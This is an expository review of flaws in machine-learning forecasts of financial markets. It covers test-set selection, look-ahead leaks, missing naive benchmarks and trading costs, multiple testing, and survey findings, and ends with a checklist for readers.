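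Lis and colleagues tuned their models only once. They scored every configuration on three 63-day validation blocks within the first 252 observations, with a gap before each block equal to the forecast horizon. They then kept the winning hyperparameters for the rest of the history, refitting the models only at the start of each test block. They state that they used the tuning scores to select parameters and that these scores are not independent estimates of future error.

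This design prevents later data from influencing the search, but it makes the search very weak. For forecasts 22 days ahead, the first training set had only 41 observations. Some configurations in the random forest grid required at least 60 observations to make a split, and others required at least 30 on each side of a split. At least 15 of the 27 configurations could not split the data at all, so the first validation block could not distinguish between them.

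The naive forecast had the lowest average loss at all three horizons. Their loss was

r − ln r − 1,

where r is the actual variance divided by the forecast variance. For one-day forecasts it averaged 0.000286 for the naive forecast, 0.000292 for HAR and 0.056 for the random forest. Such a large gap for the forest probably comes from the protocol as well as the model. In Apple's case, the models trained on 316 observations and then forecast 1,034 days without a refit, and a tree can't forecast a volatility higher than any it has seen. Lis and colleagues themselves limit their conclusions to this procedure.

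Repeating the last known value also works well for this target, much as it does for a price level. The target is a volatility estimate calculated over 252 trading days, and for one-day forecasts it shares 250 of those days with the last estimate available to the model. The naive forecast's success is therefore little evidence of whether tomorrow's volatility is predictable.

Which model wins also depends on how the results are summarised across shares and horizons. HAR with an added index of expected market volatility (the VIX) had the lowest loss in 17 of the 33 combinations of share and horizon, the naive forecast in 12 and plain HAR in four. But the VIX version did worse than plain HAR on average at every horizon, because its increases in loss were larger than its reductions. News improved on HAR in two of the 33 cases, and neither improvement remained significant once the test allowed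 for the long overlap in the target.

Pollok instead chose the penalty from the data inside a moving 250-day window. The main model, a lasso, had about 3,000 candidate inputs: recent returns and variances of some 500 shares, each measured over a day, a week and a month. Even with so many inputs, compared with three in HAR, Pollok found it hard to beat the benchmark "significantly and unambiguously" by the usual error measures. Small forecast improvements nevertheless led to considerably higher returns in simulated option portfolios, so the error measure that guides a search may not match the purpose of the forecast. Pollok also concedes that repeated experiments can overfit even a walk-forward test.

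In the bond study, Singh and colleagues chose new hyperparameters at the start of each of nine periods. They ran most models in several versions, for example with a sliding or an expanding training window, and their final comparison shows the versions with the lowest test errors. They therefore selected versions on the test data, which can affect the reported errors. For the ten-year yield, LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, had a typical error of 0.165 percentage points with an expanding window and 0.181 with a sliding one.

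In this case, however, the flaw makes the conclusion more convincing, because the naive forecast and ARIMA still came out ahead overall even though the selection favoured their more complicated competitors. The naive forecast, which has no versions to choose from, had an error of only 0.157. PatchTST, a neural network, did slightly better than both on four of the six yields in the last of the nine periods. With dozens of model versions and nine periods, a few narrow wins like this would be likely even without any real advantage.

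### Choosing the winner on the test period

Feuerriegel and Gordon tuned each model properly, using expanding walk-forward validation on the training data. They then had 63 tuned text-based models, but their main results list only the model with the lowest test error in each group. The test period therefore served as a validation set for the last and largest selection step, and each published error was measured on the same data used to select the model.

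For forecasts of the German DAX index one month ahead, the best text-based model had a typical error of 410 points, compared with 430 for the best model using only past index levels. The reported p-value of 0.006 does not account for choosing the best of 63 models. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, would raise it to 0.38. This correction is too strict for models as similar as these, but the true p-value is well above 0.006.

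Several things count in the study's favour. The benchmark was also the best of a group, although a smaller one, so selection helped both the benchmark and the winning model somewhat. Feuerriegel and Gordon published the individual models' results in a supplement, and say that most of the machine-learning models also beat the best benchmark in the cases where the winner clearly did. They also reported that the text-based models did worse than the benchmark on all three indices at a horizon of one year.

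Their main claim concerns forecasts 24 months ahead. At that horizon, the best text-based model reduced the error for the DAX from 3,701 to 2,978 points, or by 19.5%. Selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large reduction, but the 104-month test period contains only about four separate two-year periods, too few for a dependable p-value.

The study also has no naive benchmark, but its table of yearly index averages can be used to estimate how one would have performed. For two-year periods starting between 2007 and 2014, the DAX's yearly average typically changed by about 1,840 points. Adjusting for the smoothing in yearly averages raises this to roughly 2,000. By this estimate, a no-change forecast would have had a much smaller error than either published model. The index rose far above its earlier range during the test period, and training had probably led the models to predict a return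 to old levels. Adding the announcements may have improved a poor benchmark model without producing a useful forecast.

### How much can one wrong assumption add?

*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of individual errors by changing one backtest rule at a time. The study used daily data for 439 US and 186 Chinese shares, six types of model and test years from 2016 to 2024. In the correct version of the backtest, the model uses information up to one day's close and trades at the next day's opening price. It buys the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and pays 0.05% per trade.

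The table shows the Sharpe ratio of the correct version for US shares with a five-day horizon, followed by the change each error caused. The LSTM is a neural network for sequences, and the momentum rule ranks shares by their recent returns.

| Version of the backtest | Ridge regression | LSTM | Momentum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Moving averages include days after the decision | +19.43 | +4.67 | 0.00 |
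| Trades at the opening price, using that day's later prices | +21.65 | +4.26 | +5.41 |
| Scales the inputs with data from the whole history | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Estimates links between shares from later returns too | −0.05 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Trades at the closing price that produced the signal | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.03 |

Two of the errors had very large effects, and the other three had little effect in most settings. Hardly anyone would believe a Sharpe ratio of 20, but a reader might believe the LSTM's 4.9. A model search would also favor models that exploit the leak, because ridge regression gained about four times as much from the future data as the LSTM did. Ridge regression's lead in the leaky backtest would mostly reflect how well it used information no trader could have had.

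The small effects can still matter. A Transformer, another type of neural network, had a Sharpe ratio of −0.20 in the correct version of the same test. Each of the three minor errors raised the ratio by between 0.26 and 0.41, enough to turn a loss into a small profit, although some of the increase may be random variation in training.

A timing error can also make a strategy look worse. *QuantCortex* tested four strategies on US sector funds and country funds from 2018 to 2025, keeping the portfolio decisions fixed and changing only the accounting. One wrong rule credited each new portfolio with the return of the period just before it could be bought. For a strategy that buys recent losers, this meant counting the losses that had prompted the purchases. That strategy's Sharpe ratio on sector funds dropped from 0.44 to 0.06.

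Trading costs also changed the ranking. On country funds, boosted trees had a higher Sharpe ratio than a momentum strategy without costs (0.41 versus 0.36), but a lower one when every purchase and sale cost 0.13% (0.31 versus 0.33). A grid search that ignores costs will tend to select configurations that trade often.

The same study shows how reporting only the best run can mislead. On sector funds, boosted trees averaged a Sharpe ratio of 0.53 over five random starting values, below the momentum strategy's 0.60. One of the five runs beat momentum, so researchers who reported only that run could have claimed that machine learning outperforms momentum.

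*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, by Nikolopoulos, proposes testing the whole modeling procedure, including data preparation and tuning, on five artificial markets before trusting it on a real one. The artificial markets include pure noise, clustered volatility and prices that bounce between buying and selling quotes. A procedure fails if the model it selects performs implausibly well in any of them. Nikolopoulos recommends that the auditor keep some of the market settings secret, because researchers could tune their procedure to pass a known test.

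Simulations on pure noise show why the test has to include the search. When the best of 50 independent strategies was chosen using 2,520 days of data, it passed an ordinary 5% significance test on the same data in 92% of cases. Passing the audit rules out only certain errors and doesn't show that a forecast is good enough to trade.

### What surveys of the literature find

The most detailed recent count covers trading systems built on large language models, not grid searches on price data. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) examined 91 papers, 75 of which contained a trading test, and fixed the questions and five predictions before coding any of them.

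| Reporting practice | Share of the 75 papers |
|---|---|
| Compares with buying and holding, or with an index | 63% |
| Deducts no trading costs | 51% |
| Does not discuss how many versions the researchers tried | 52% |
| Reports a number of trials, without correcting for it | 31% |
| Corrects a result for the number of trials | 9% |

The 31% figure is too high because 13 of the 23 papers that gave a number had counted repeated runs of one configuration with different random starting values. Only the other ten gave the number of candidates searched, which is needed to correct for the search. If we count these ten and the papers that reported a corrected result, 23% disclosed their search or adjusted for it.

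The median test lasted 12 months. Thirteen papers stated a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0. On one year of data, the best of about 27 independent strategies with no skill would reach 2.0 on average, so readers can't judge such a result without knowing the number of trials.

These shares describe one curated collection of papers, and language models coded them. A script checked that every supporting quotation appeared in the paper, and a second coder agreed on the reporting of trials in 89% of a sample of 18. Zhang sells research tools in this field but released the data for others to check. The published counts don't show how many researchers tuned on their test period, which is hard to tell when a paper describes its search only briefly.

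*Bitcoin Price Prediction* (2026), a survey that discusses 23 studies in detail, concludes that the vast majority of papers use evaluation methods that cannot establish real predictive ability. Its examples include a much-cited 2018 study by McNally and colleagues, which had a hit rate of 52% on a single chronological split. Confirming such a small lead over 50% takes about 2,500 test days. Another example is a 2025 study by Köse and colleagues, which compared several models without a naive forecast. The survey also finds that researchers typically pick the best of several models on one test window.

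The apparent successes in forecasting returns largely disappear when researchers prepare the data in the same way and compare every method on it. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026), from the US Office of Financial Research, tests about a dozen methods on shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and several other markets, with each method using only a series' own past. Asset returns proved nearly unforecastable. Machine-learning and hybrid methods did help with other financial series, such as indicators of banks' condition and small price gaps between related assets.

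### What to check in a paper

A reader can save time by starting with the faults that would make the rest of the paper irrelevant.

1. Find out whether the model forecasts returns or price levels. If the only evidence is a high R² or a close-fitting chart of price levels, the paper has not shown any skill.
2. Look for a naive benchmark on the same test days. For prices this is the last known price, and for a hit rate it is the share of days on which the price rose. Without it, the winning configuration may simply be the best copy of yesterday's price.
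3. Check when each input became available and at what price the simulated trades took place. If the paper doesn't say, even a very large profit could come from a single timing error.
4. Check how the researchers cut the folds. Shuffled folds with overlapping labels inflate the scores and favour flexible configurations. If the paper mentions only "cross-validation", the reader can't rule this out.
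5. Identify the data that decided the final choice, including the choice between types of model and between random starting values. If the reported score comes from those data, it is a validation score, whatever the paper calls it. With 100 configurations and 250 days, luck alone can add between about 4.5 and eight percentage points to the hit rate. A paper that gives both scores, as the architecture search on bond data did, lets the reader see the drop.
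6. Count the configurations, bearing in mind that the final grid is usually only part of the search. If there is no list, an ordinary p-value overstates the evidence by an unknown amount, and the reader can't calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio.
7. Work out how precise the test is. If the paper gives no interval for a hit rate measured over one year, the reader should assume a standard error of about three percentage points for next-day forecasts and about 12 for 20-day forecasts.
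8. Look for trading costs if the paper claims a profit. Without them, the forecasts may still be better than chance, but the profit is unproven. Zhang suggests that authors also report the cost level at which the profit disappears, which readers can compare with what they would pay themselves.
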